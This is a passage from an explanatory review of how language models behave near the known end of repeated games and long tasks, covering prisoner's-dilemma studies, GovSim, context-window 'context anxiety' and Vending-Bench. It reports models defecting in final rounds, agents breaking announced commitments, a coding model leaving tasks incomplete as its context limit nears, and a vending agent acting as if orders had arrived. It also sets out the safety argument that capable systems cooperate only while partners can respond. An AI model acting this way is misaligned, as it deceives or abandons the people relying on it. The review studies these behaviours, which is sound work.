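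*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* describes a similar comparison between 50-round games with a known end and games with a 5 percent chance of stopping after each round. It does not report separate results for the two kinds of game or name the language models. The part of the prompt it prints does not include the game's length. The games with random stopping would last 20 rounds on average, so even separate results would have mixed the effect of a known end with that of a longer game. Experiments in 2026 made more direct comparisons with newer models.

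### Changing the chance of another round

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used only games with a random end. They told the models the probability that a match would stop after each round, which was 10, 25 or 75 percent depending on the tournament. These tournaments tested whether a model cooperates less when it has less to gain from future rounds, which is the incentive behind the endgame effect. They could not reveal last-round defection, because the models could not know in advance which round would be the last.

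Each of the main tournaments began with two copies each of two language models and ten simple programs, including tit-for-tat and Grim. Every player met every other. There were five phases, and the more successful players in one phase received more copies in the next. The payoffs were the same as Ann and Bob's, so cooperating with a Grim player was worthwhile if the match had at least a 50 percent chance of continuing. The chance was high enough in the first two kinds of tournament, but it was only 25 percent in the third.

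| Model | Cooperation with 10% chance of stopping | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 80% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less when matches were likely to end immediately, much as the theory predicts, while GPT-4o mini cooperated even more. In a separate tournament with a 10 percent chance of stopping, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 96 percent of the time, but Payne and Alloui-Cros did not test it with shorter matches.

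GPT-4o mini's higher cooperation rate in shorter matches may not reflect a change in strategy. When matches have a 75 percent chance of stopping after each round, about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, compared with about one in ten when the chance is 10 percent. A player who opens with cooperation and sometimes retaliates later will therefore have a higher cooperation rate in short matches, even with the same strategy. After a round of mutual cooperation, GPT-4o mini cooperated again at least 99 percent of the time in all three kinds of tournament. Even so, it is surprising that it did not become less cooperative when future rounds were less likely.

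This explanation does not fit Gemini 2.5 Flash's fall to 2 percent, because the model must have defected in nearly all its opening moves. Its smaller fall from 85 to 77 percent is less informative, because its cooperation rate after mutual cooperation barely changed, from 99 to 98 percent, so most of the difference came from other situations. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and GPT-4o mini made just 194 moves before dying out in the tournament with a 75 percent chance of stopping.

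The models had to explain each move before making it. In a sample from that tournament, 146 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 148 explanations mentioned the chance of the match ending, compared with 3 of GPT-4o mini's 10. One of GPT-4o mini's explanations mentioned the 75 percent chance that the game would end after any round, but the model still cooperated, to build trust in case the game continued. Some of GPT-4's last-round explanations in Guo's work similarly included the relevant fact about the end, but the model did not act on it.

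In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated after miscalculating the expected length of a match as four rounds instead of 1.33. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as evidence that the model's written reasoning helps determine its move. A single case cannot establish that, because the model might have cooperated anyway. A stronger test would insert correct and incorrect calculations into otherwise identical explanations and compare the moves that followed.

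## Comparisons of language models with a known last round, 2026

In January 2026, Pal and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B on the same game with and without a known end. The prompt gave the length as 10 rounds in one version and "at least 10 rounds" in the other, which left open whether round 10 was the last.

### Exactly ten rounds or at least ten

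The payoffs were the same as Ann and Bob's. Each prompt included the current round number, all earlier choices and scores, and an instruction to reply with a single letter and no explanation. Every model played every other model and a copy of itself, which makes 15 pairs. Each pair played one game in each version.

When the game lasted at least ten rounds, all five models cooperated in every round. When it lasted exactly ten, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, and it did so in all five of its games. The other four models cooperated to the end, even against GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore scored 32 points against each of them while they scored 27, and two copies of GPT-5 playing each other scored 28 each.

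Pal and colleagues conclude that none of the models used backward induction, but GPT-5's choices do not show that it couldn't. Defecting only in round 10 is the best plan against a partner who would retaliate but never defect first, and four of GPT-5's five partners never defected first. GPT-5 could have gained by defecting in round 9 only when playing the fifth, a copy of itself, and the prompt did not identify the partner.

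The 15 games provide less evidence than their number suggests. Every game with a known end reached round 10 after nine rounds of mutual cooperation, so each model received the same final prompt whoever its partner was. Pal and colleagues also set the temperature to zero for every model except GPT-5. They therefore learned what each model does in one situation under one wording, but not how often it would do the same if the wording or the earlier rounds were different.

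GPT-5, which the experimenters had set to high reasoning effort, may have defected because it could reason privately before giving its letter. Reasoning alone probably does not fully explain the difference, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google also designed to reason before answering, cooperated in round 10.

### Why four models cooperated in round 10

Another experiment by Pal and colleagues helps to explain the cooperation in round 10. They described a single encounter with the same payoffs, said there would be no further interaction, and asked each model for its choice 50 times.

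| Model | Times it cooperated in a single game, out of 50 | Choice in round 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | Cooperate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | Cooperate |
| GPT-4o | 0 | Cooperate |
| GPT-5 | 0 | Defect |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | Cooperate |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o always defected in the single game, so something about the repeated game led them to cooperate in round 10. They may not have treated round 10 as the end, or they may have been continuing a pattern of nine identical moves or repaying a partner who had cooperated nine times.

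Llama 3.3 70B cooperated even when there were explicitly no future rounds, so its cooperation in round 10 does not show whether it noticed the end. It may have favoured the letter L, which stood for cooperation and came first in every prompt. Any such preference was not absolute, because the model chose R in all 50 trials that followed mutual cooperation when the prompt told it to exploit the other agent as much as possible.

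Pal and colleagues call the four models' failure to defect remarkable. Whether it was a mistake depends on what the models were supposed to achieve. The prompt defined the final reward as the total number of points but included no instruction to maximize it. The models had a general instruction to follow specified goals, but the ten-round games specified none.

### Telling a model to maximise its points

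Pal and colleagues tested a prompt with the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", but only in games described as lasting "several rounds". They prompted each model 50 times for the first round and 50 times for each possible outcome of a previous round.

| Model | Cooperation in first round, without and with the sentence | Cooperation after mutual cooperation, without and with the sentence |
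|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50, 0 | 50, 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41, 0 | 50, 12 |
| GPT-4o | 50, 0 | 50, 15 |
| GPT-5 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

Defecting immediately is a doubtful way to maximise points in a game of unknown length, because the partner may retaliate for many rounds. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o seem to have applied the argument for defecting in a single game to a repeated one. Given the same sentence in a ten-round game, they would probably defect from the first round, leaving no cooperation to break down at the end.

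GPT-5's choices were more consistent. It defected in the single game and in the known last round, but cooperated in a game of unknown length even when instructed to maximise its own points. A player that cooperates to earn points in later rounds would do the same.

Adding the sentence to the ten-round game would be most informative for Llama 3.3 70B. If it then cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, its cooperation in round 10 without the sentence would have been due to the lack of a goal, not to a failure to notice the end. Other sentences had equally large effects in both directions. When asked to exploit the other agent, none of the five models ever cooperated after mutual cooperation, but all five always did when asked to "be a saint". A few words of instruction may therefore strongly affect how readily a model defects in a known last round, but these experiments did not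 combine such instructions with a known end.

### Changing the probability of stopping

In another set of prompts, Pal and colleagues told the models that the game had a 1, 10, 20 or 50 percent chance of ending after each round. Even at 50 percent, these payoffs make cooperating against a Grim player exactly as good as defecting. A model that cooperated at all four probabilities was therefore not necessarily making a mistake, as long as it punished defection as harshly as Grim does.

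At every probability of stopping, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and almost never otherwise. But mentioning that the game could end did change its behaviour. After mutual defection, it cooperated in 28 of 50 trials when the prompt said "several rounds", and in none when the prompt gave a 1 percent chance of stopping.

Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved the same way at all four probabilities, but its strategy is easier to exploit. It defected after a partner had taken advantage of it, then returned to cooperation after a round of mutual defection. A partner who always defects would therefore alternate between earning 5 points and 1 point, starting with 5. This averages 3 points per round, the same as steady cooperation, but the larger payoff comes first, so constant defection is the better reply whenever the game might stop.

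GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did respond to the chance of stopping. After exploiting its partner, GPT-5 cooperated in 43 of 50 trials when that chance was 1 percent, but in only 9 of 50 when it was 50 percent. It still cooperated in 49 of 50 first rounds at 50 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in 49 of 50 first rounds at 1 percent. It cooperated in far fewer at 50 percent, but the size of the drop is uncertain because one table in the supplement gives 10 and another implies 23.

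Akata and colleagues found that the older GPT-4 defected in every round when the prompt gave any probability of stopping, however small. Pal and colleagues also point out that GPT-4o did not react this way.

### Twenty-five models over ten rounds

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. Its analysis of late behaviour uses 7,668 ten-round sequences. Every prompt gave the total number of rounds and the current round number. The table lists cooperation rates for some of the models.

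| Model | Sequences | Round 1 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100% | 62.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100% | 62.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100% | 64.4% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100% | 65.5% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9% | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 62.5% | 32.1% | 30.4% | 0% |
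| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7% | 50.0% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

A note in the supplement lists 7 to 20 sequences per model, but this appears to be an error. The larger counts in the table total 7,668 across all the models and match the percentages. For example, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of 61 sequences (54.1 percent) in round 9 and in none in round 10.

Affonso distinguishes three patterns. In one, Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated more than half the time in the last round, when nobody could punish them for defecting. He suggests that these models value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that they still wrote about fairness and mutual benefit in round 10. But he acknowledges that they may not be inclined to apply backward induction to decisions about cooperation.

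Gemini 3 Pro shows the second pattern, cooperating until doing so can no longer bring a later benefit. Affonso compares this to the 1982 reputation model, in which selfish players imitate cooperative ones until late in the game. GPT-5 Nano shows the third pattern. Its cooperation rate never exceeded 2.7 percent, so the rate had little room to fall at the end.

The evidence does not fully support the comparison with the reputation model, because other kinds of player can produce the same pattern. Affonso points out that the Gemini 3 models wrote about trust and reputation through round 9, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect". This is weak support, since a model about to defect will naturally use different words from one about to cooperate.

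Some models from companies other than Google also defected suddenly late in the game. Affonso's second pattern requires cooperation above 50 percent in round 9 and below 10 percent in round 10. GPT-4.1 narrowly missed the round 9 threshold, but its cooperation rate fell by 46 percentage points in the last round, nearly as much as Gemini 3 Pro's. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 29 points, so not all of Anthropic's larger models kept cooperating either.

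### Retaliation and the end of the game

A model may defect because its partner has just defected. The average cooperation rate in round 10, the last round, therefore reflects both this retaliation and defection because the game is ending. Suppose Ann plays tit-for-tat with ten partners. Six always cooperate, two always defect, and two cooperate through round 7 and then defect. Ann cooperates with all ten in round 1, with eight in rounds 2 through 8, and with six in rounds 9 and 10. Her cooperation rate falls from 80 to 60 percent near the end, although she is reacting only to what her partners did.

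The nine largest models in Affonso's study, including all those in the table except GPT-5 Nano, played only against fixed programs. Thirteen programs took part in the prisoner's dilemma, including tit-for-tat, Grim, one that always cooperated, one that always defected and one that chose at random. A model that retaliates would defect against some of these programs in round 10 whether or not it had been told that the game was ending.

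Affonso also reports how each model responded to its opponent's previous move, averaged over all rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after cooperation and 4.5 percent of the time after defection. Let s be the share of its opponents that cooperated in round 9. If it responded in round 10 as it did on average, its cooperation rate would be

0.928s + 0.045(1 − s)

The formula gives the observed 56.9 percent when s is about 0.59. Retaliation alone could account for nearly all of the model's defections in round 10, and its cooperation with a friendly partner might not have fallen at all. Over the whole game, however, its opponents cooperated in about 72 percent of the previous rounds. If they cooperated equally often in round 9, the formula gives 68 percent cooperation in round 10, and the observed rate would include a modest endgame effect. The published averages are not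 enough to determine which explanation is correct.

Retaliation cannot explain why Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell to zero in round 10, the last round, because some of the programs it faced never defect. Overall, it cooperated 77.5 percent of the time after an opponent cooperated, but this figure includes round 10. If its opponents cooperated as often in round 9 as they did on average, the rate for the earlier rounds was about 87 percent. Until the last round, it therefore returned cooperation almost as reliably as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

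A clearer analysis would count a model's choice in round 10 only when its partner had cooperated in all nine earlier rounds. Affonso has published the choices from each round, so other researchers could do this without running new games.

The averages also combine several kinds of game: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and games in which players contribute to a shared fund or harvest a common resource. Defecting against a cooperator gains a player 1 extra point in the mildest prisoner's dilemma and 4 in the harshest. In the harshest version, the defector gets 7 points and the cooperator gets 0, while two cooperators get 3 each. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would therefore average 3.5 points per round, more than they would get by always cooperating. Separate results for each version would show whether models defect more in round 10 when there is more to gain.

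### One model, two very different results

The two studies differ in many ways besides the models they tested.

| | Pal and colleagues | Affonso |
|---|---|---|
| Newest models | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Replies | One letter, with private reasoning possible for some models | Written reasoning along with each choice |
| Temperature | 0 for all models except GPT-5 | 1 |
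| Opponents | The five models | Fixed programs for the nine largest models, and other models as well for the remaining 16 |
| Repetitions | One game per pair | One per combination of game and opponent for the nine largest models, and five for the rest |
| Same game without a known end | Yes | No |

Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B. It cooperated in every ten-round game that Pal and colleagues ran. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated, and 22 percent after its opponent had defected. The difference between the two studies' results for this model is larger than most differences between models within either study.

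The difference in results may be partly due to how the prompts named the options. In Pal and colleagues' games, a model could cooperate ten times by repeating the letter L. Affonso chose the pair of letters at random for each game and shuffled the order of the options in every round. In one example in his supplement, the letter for cooperation changes from one round to the next, which would confuse a model that tended to repeat earlier letters. The higher temperature, different opponents and additional games could also have contributed.

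GPT-4o cooperated in round 10 in Pal and colleagues' study, while GPT-4.1 almost never did in Affonso's. This difference may not be due to the models alone. The newer model may be more inclined to defect at the end, or writing out its reasoning may have led it to defect. Testing both models with both kinds of prompt would separate these explanations.

### Makers and model generations

Affonso found that overall cooperation changed greatly between generations of models from the same company. It fell from 50.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3 percent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

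A more cooperative model generation can have a larger endgame effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in only 5.5 percent of its choices in round 9, so its rate could hardly fall further. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated far more overall, but Affonso classes both it and Gemini 3 Pro as models that defect at the very end.

Affonso finds that a model's maker predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability does. Models from the same maker still differed a great deal. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time and GPT-5.3 only 23.0 percent. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7 percent. GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds in the games that Pal and colleagues ran, while the much smaller GPT-5 Nano defected almost constantly in Affonso's.

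Some of the reported differences also come from the choice of opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, cooperated 39.8 percent of the time, about 30 percentage points less than Anthropic's larger models. Haiku also played against other language models, many of which defected often. Its opponents had defected in half of the previous rounds, compared with 28 percent for Claude Opus 4.6's opponents. If Haiku had responded to cooperation and defection as it did, but had faced the same mix of the two as Opus 4.6, its cooperation rate in rounds 2 through 10 would have been about 51 percent instead of 37, removing nearly half of the gap between the two models. This estimate is rough because a model's own choices affect how often its opponents defect.

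Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models cooperate more because of constitutional AI, a training method that uses a written set of principles to judge a model's answers. He acknowledges that his data cannot establish the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation fell sharply in round 10, which suggests that any such effect on last-round behaviour varies between versions. Later versions would therefore need their own last-round tests.

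### Scoring a hidden end as a known one

Researchers can also mistake cooperation in a game with a hidden end for a refusal to defect at a known one. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) corrects this mistake, which appeared in the paper's first version. Language models played a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Ann and Bob's and could send each other messages. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts stated the current round number and not the total.

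The first version of the paper described these as games of 7 to 15 rounds in which the players knew the upper limit. It compared the models' choices with the constant defection that backward induction predicts when the end is known, but that prediction did not apply because the players did not know when the game would end. Average cooperation stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 through round 15, far from constant defection. Pechon-Elkins and Chun no longer count this as a departure from backward induction, and now describe it as consistent with the high early cooperation that researchers find in people.

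Their correction also uncovered a technical fault. A limit of 1,024 tokens cut off some models before they had answered, and the software silently replaced the empty replies with a fixed move. If a model reasons longest in the last round, its replies would be cut off most often there. The fixed move could then look like last-round defection or hide it, depending on whether that move was to defect or cooperate. The corrected cooperation figures include only valid replies. Affonso avoided this problem by excluding games with unreadable replies, which he puts at less than 1 percent.

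One part of the corrected analysis still depends on the number of rounds left. Pechon-Elkins and Chun measure how closely a model's choices follow the payoffs by comparing them with a formula that estimates the value of each move. The formula reduces the benefit of future cooperation once fewer than ten rounds remain. Players could make the same calculation only if they knew the length of the game. Pechon-Elkins and Chun caution that the resulting number summarizes how well the formula fits and does not measure a model's rationality.

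### Broken promises over ten rounds

A player who keeps promises only to protect its reputation has no reason to keep one in a known last round. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language-model agents play six games for ten rounds, using GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do and then chose an action. The agents then rated how much they trusted each other, and these ratings became part of the next round's prompt.

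Shi and colleagues report how often agents broke their announcements in each round. In groups of a single model, the rate stayed high in some cases, fell quickly or gradually in others, and rose in one. They do not describe a sudden increase in the last round. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, Claude Opus 4.6 broke nearly all its announcements in the first round and only 8 percent by the last, the opposite of the pattern expected from a concern for reputation alone. These results are evidence about the effect of a known end only if the agents knew there would be ten rounds.

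Even with a known last round, the rate of broken announcements would not show whether agents stopped cooperating. In the Diner's Dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally, so each person gains by ordering an expensive meal, although all would be better off if everyone ordered a cheap one. Groups of Llama 4 Maverick agents cooperated but broke 98 percent of their announcements, because they announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke 97 percent and ordered expensive meals throughout. An agent could also defect in the last round without breaking its announcement, if it had announced that it would defect.

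## Reward-trained language models and longer tasks with an end, 2024 to 2026

A language model trained with reinforcement learning can find out by practice that defecting in the last round earns more reward, which the models in the earlier experiments had no chance to do.

### Training on ten-round games

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained small language models on games of exactly ten rounds. One was a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Ann and Bob's. Its prompts labeled the options A and B and didn't include the game's name. Each model played against copies of itself.

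The basic training method, multi-agent GRPO (group relative policy optimization), plays many games at once. For each move, it adds up the player's discounted points from that round to the end of the game and subtracts the other games' average. The difference is the move's advantage, and training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely.

Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all cooperated some of the time at first, then drifted towards defection. In three further runs with Qwen 2.5 7B, the average reward ended at 1 point per round, which two players earn only if both defect in all ten rounds.

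The more likely explanation is that the models learned to defect before they had learned to reward each other's cooperation, as Baker's selfish learners probably did. Unravelling is also possible. The printed instructions for another of the games mention "multiple independent rounds" without giving a number, but a model that sees all the earlier rounds could learn from training that games always stop after the tenth. However, Piche and colleagues found no difference between training on fixed-length and random-length games.

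Because Piche and colleagues report average rewards and not cooperation in each round, their results do not show whether defection began in round 10.

### Credit for helping a partner in the last round

Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, a method that changes how much credit a move receives. Ann's credit in round t is

A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [sum over earlier rounds k of γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)]

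Here A₁ is Ann's advantage, A₂ is Bob's, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. Ann gets extra credit for moves that help Bob if the earlier rounds went well for her, and for moves that hurt him if they went badly. Most of the models trained this way learned to play much like tit-for-tat.

The added term also applies in round 10, when Bob can no longer respond. Suppose both players already cooperate in nearly every game, but Ann defects in the last round of one. Training divides all points by 5, so Ann's gain of 2 points becomes an advantage of 0.4, and Bob's loss of 3 points becomes an advantage of −0.6. Ann's advantage in each earlier round includes a discounted share of her late gain, which makes the sum in brackets about 1.45. Piche and colleagues set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.9, so the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × (−0.6) × 1.45, or −0.39, which reduces Ann's credit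 for defecting from 0.4 to about 0.01.

With these settings, a model gains almost nothing in training by defecting in round 10, the last round, even if it can keep track of the rounds. Cooperating in that round therefore does not mean it has failed to notice the end.

The models seem to have cooperated in most last rounds. They averaged 2.96 points per round when playing copies of themselves. If both players had cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, they would have averaged 2.8. Even if every lost point came from round 10, and the two copies chose independently, each would have defected in that round in only about 31 percent of games. The true figure may be much lower, since Piche and colleagues mention occasional unstable training runs that could account for the lost points.

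They also used ordinary GRPO to train a new model against a frozen one trained with Advantage Alignment. The new model learned to cooperate, which Piche and colleagues describe as the best response to a partner that plays much like tit-for-tat. Over ten rounds, the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate nine times and then defect, but in the game they used for this test, late defection would hardly have affected the rewards.

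In that game, called Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. One values each coin at 10 points and the other at 1, and the roles vary at random. Cooperative players leave all ten coins to whoever values them more, which earns each player an average of 50 points per round, or 500 over the game. In the last round, the player with the lower value could instead claim all ten coins. The rules would then split the coins equally, giving that player 5 points. Since a player has the lower value half the time, the expected gain is 2.5 points, or 0.5 percent of the 500.

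Changing the model's rewards can also make cooperation last until the end. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a small Gemma model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with moral rewards for each move. Suppose Ann loses 3 points whenever she defects against a partner who has just cooperated. Defecting in round 10 then earns her 2 points instead of 5, while cooperating earns 3, so she has no reason to defect even if she knows it is the last round.

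Tennant and colleagues did not test this, because their prompt contained each player's previous move and a statement that the two had played before, but no round number. Adding the round number and a fixed length to the training games would show whether the moral reward is enough.

### Paying into a shared fund

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a language model play a public-goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups, and decided how many tokens to contribute to that group's fund. The experimenters multiplied the contributions to each fund by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the group's members. In one of the groups, members could then reward or punish each other. A punishment cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 tokens from the target.

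If all seven agents are in the same group, an agent gets back 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes. When everyone contributes 20 tokens, each ends up with 32. An agent that contributes nothing while the other six contribute 20 each ends up with about 47.

A player who defects in the last round can still be punished, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, because members see the contributions before the round ends. A purely selfish agent would not pay to punish at that point, but people might. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that in a similar 2006 experiment with people, 86 percent of participants were still giving at least 15 of their 20 tokens in the final rounds.

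The language models' prompts gave the current round but not the total number of rounds, so the game had a hidden end. The table shows four of the nine models and settings.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Change over the game |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | Rose towards the maximum |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | Hardly changed |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | Swung between high and low |
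| o1-mini | 5.4 | Fell towards zero |

The fall in o1-mini's contributions came far too early to be an endgame effect. Other members punished one o1-mini agent in round 1, leaving it with a loss of about 11 tokens. It moved to the group without punishments and gave nothing in round 2, with 13 rounds still to play. It said that nobody in that group could make it contribute.

The o1-preview agent that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues followed did give less in round 15, contributing 10 tokens even though it argued in its explanation for giving the full 20. But it had alternated between cooperation and defection throughout the game, and the experimenters could afford to run it only once.

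An o3-mini agent gave 10 tokens in each of the 15 rounds. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues remark that it did not consider endgame effects in the last round, but the prompt did not identify that round as the last. The agent's explanation even mentioned avoiding a "future need for sanctions".

The agents saw only the five most recent rounds, so the history in the prompt stopped growing early in the game. This makes the game a good setting for a test in which half the groups learn that round 15 is the last. However, each prompt also repeated the agent's own explanations for its recent choices, which may encourage it to keep making the same choices.

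### Emptying a shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a resource for up to 12 months. In one version, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what everyone took, and talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. If less than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses permanently.

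When the lake is full, the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each. If the fishers know that month 12 is the last, they should empty the lake then, because any fish they leave behind are worth nothing to them. Their total catch over the year would rise from 600 tons to 650. A single owner would do the same, so a large final catch is not by itself a sign of defection. It would be defection if the five agreed to take 20 tons each and one of them then took 40.

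Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested never kept the resource going for all 12 months. GPT-4o, the most successful of the 15 models, did so in 53 percent of runs. Llama 3 8B and 70B exhausted the resource in the first month of every run, when even a selfish agent had good reason to preserve it because most of the year was still ahead.

The measures that Piatti and colleagues use would show little about the final month. Their efficiency score reaches its maximum at 600 tons, so it is the same whether the agents leave 50 tons in the lake or take everything. "Over-usage" is the share of catches above the sustainable level, and the last month accounts for only 5 of the 60 catches in a full run. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses GovSim with newer models, keeps the 12-month limit, and also reports measures for whole runs.

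A shrinking stock can also make an agent appear greedier when its behaviour has not changed. Suppose Ann always takes 10 tons. If the other four take 15 each from a full lake, 30 tons remain and grow to 60 by the next month. The sustainable catch is now 6 tons each, so Ann is overfishing by taking the same 10. Testing for an endgame effect would therefore require comparing catches at the same stock level in games with and without a known end.

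Piatti and colleagues got better results with a prompt asking agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) quotes the prompt, which includes a warning that if everyone takes more than the sustainable amount, the shared resources "will decrease next month". The simulation ends after month 12, so agents that held back in that month would be following a warning that no longer applied. The warning might also lead them to expect the simulation to continue.

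### Running out of context

An agent working alone can also face an end, such as when a long programming job fills its context window, the limited amount of text a language model can hold at once. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, noticed that as Claude Sonnet 4.5 approached this limit, it started summarising its progress and moved more quickly to finish its tasks. It also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it appeared to expect the window to run out, even if plenty of room remained. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety" (Fortune, 2025).

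Hurrying of this kind is a horizon effect, because the agent's behaviour depends on how many tokens it estimates it has left. Suppose testing a program properly takes 20,000 tokens and writing a summary takes 5,000. With 100,000 tokens left, the agent should do both. With 10,000 left, it should skip the full tests and write the summary, or it may leave the user with nothing. If it has 100,000 left but estimates 10,000, it will skip the tests unnecessarily.

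When a context window fills up, the user can still inspect the work, complain about it or switch to another product, so the agent is not defecting. The limit affects only what the agent can still do. The agent's behavior is closer to that of the simulated robot Hopper, which dived forward just before its episode ended.

Cognition's account is based on its experience building a product, not on a controlled experiment. The agent also has more text to track as the context window fills, which could cause mistakes by itself. Code with Andrea's *Have you noticed that AI coding agents often perform worse*, a programmer's blog post, describes agents that miss instructions and repeat work late in long sessions, even though the window still has room. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also warns developers that performance may suffer if they do not shorten long transcripts.

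The model began summarising its work and closing tasks, which careless mistakes caused by a crowded window would not explain. This suggests that it was responding to the limit. According to fischerafael's blog post *The model that learned to worry*, the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and Cognition responded by switching on a larger window of a million tokens. If the hurrying stopped while the amount of text stayed the same, the expected limit was probably the cause. A proper test would give two copies of a model identical transcripts, tell one that it has 10,000 tokens left and the other 500,000, and compare how thoroughly they finish the job.

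In such a test, the experimenter could also check for something closer to defection by telling some copies of the model that a user will review the work and others that nobody will. If the model does less careful work near the limit only when it expects no review, its earlier care may have depended on the consequences.

### The last days of a simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (2025) has a language model run a simulated vending machine, ordering products and arranging restocking. In the shortest run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the model acted as if orders had arrived before they had. When restocking failed, it looked for a support team that did not exist, then announced by email that the business was closing. The simulation kept charging fees, and the model sent another email to protest.

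The closing notice came at message 245 of 1,076, and the model had invented the ending itself, so this was a breakdown rather than a reaction to a deadline. The episode still shows that a model can be badly wrong about when a task ends, as with the context window, so experimenters should check when an agent expects the task to end before they interpret its behaviour.

*AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark for vending businesses, reports that Vending-Bench 2 extends the simulation to a full year and that its Arena version has several agents compete, each with one machine. It is unclear whether the agents behave differently in the last days of that year, but they have good reasons to if they know the closing date. If deliveries take five days, for example, an order placed three days before the end would never arrive. A sensible seller would therefore stop ordering and may cut prices to sell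 its remaining stock, unless the final score also gives credit for unsold stock.

A seller with no competitors would do all of this, so none of it is defection. An agent would be defecting if it stopped paying a supplier because the supplier could no longer refuse its next order, or if it broke a pricing agreement with a rival on the last day. The single-machine version could help separate clearance sales from price wars. If prices fell by 10 percent in the final week without rivals and by 25 percent with them, competition near the end could explain the extra 15 percentage points.

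Total profit would not be enough to detect this, since the final week is only about 2 percent of the year, so an experimenter would need daily prices, orders and payments. An unpaid bill might also be an oversight, because the agent would have a year of transactions behind it by then. Running the same business with the same records, but with another year to go, would help distinguish an oversight from a response to the approaching end.

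## Arguments from late defection to larger AI systems

No real supplier loses money when a simulated vending business leaves its last bill unpaid, but some writers on AI safety worry that a much more capable system would treat people the same way once it had nothing more to gain from them. Their argument has four steps.

1. Training rewards a system for cooperating because its partners can reward or punish what it does.
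2. The system therefore learns to cooperate only while it expects such responses.
3. A capable system notices when its dealings with a partner are about to end, or when the partner's response no longer matters to it.
4. The system then stops cooperating.

### Where the argument comes from

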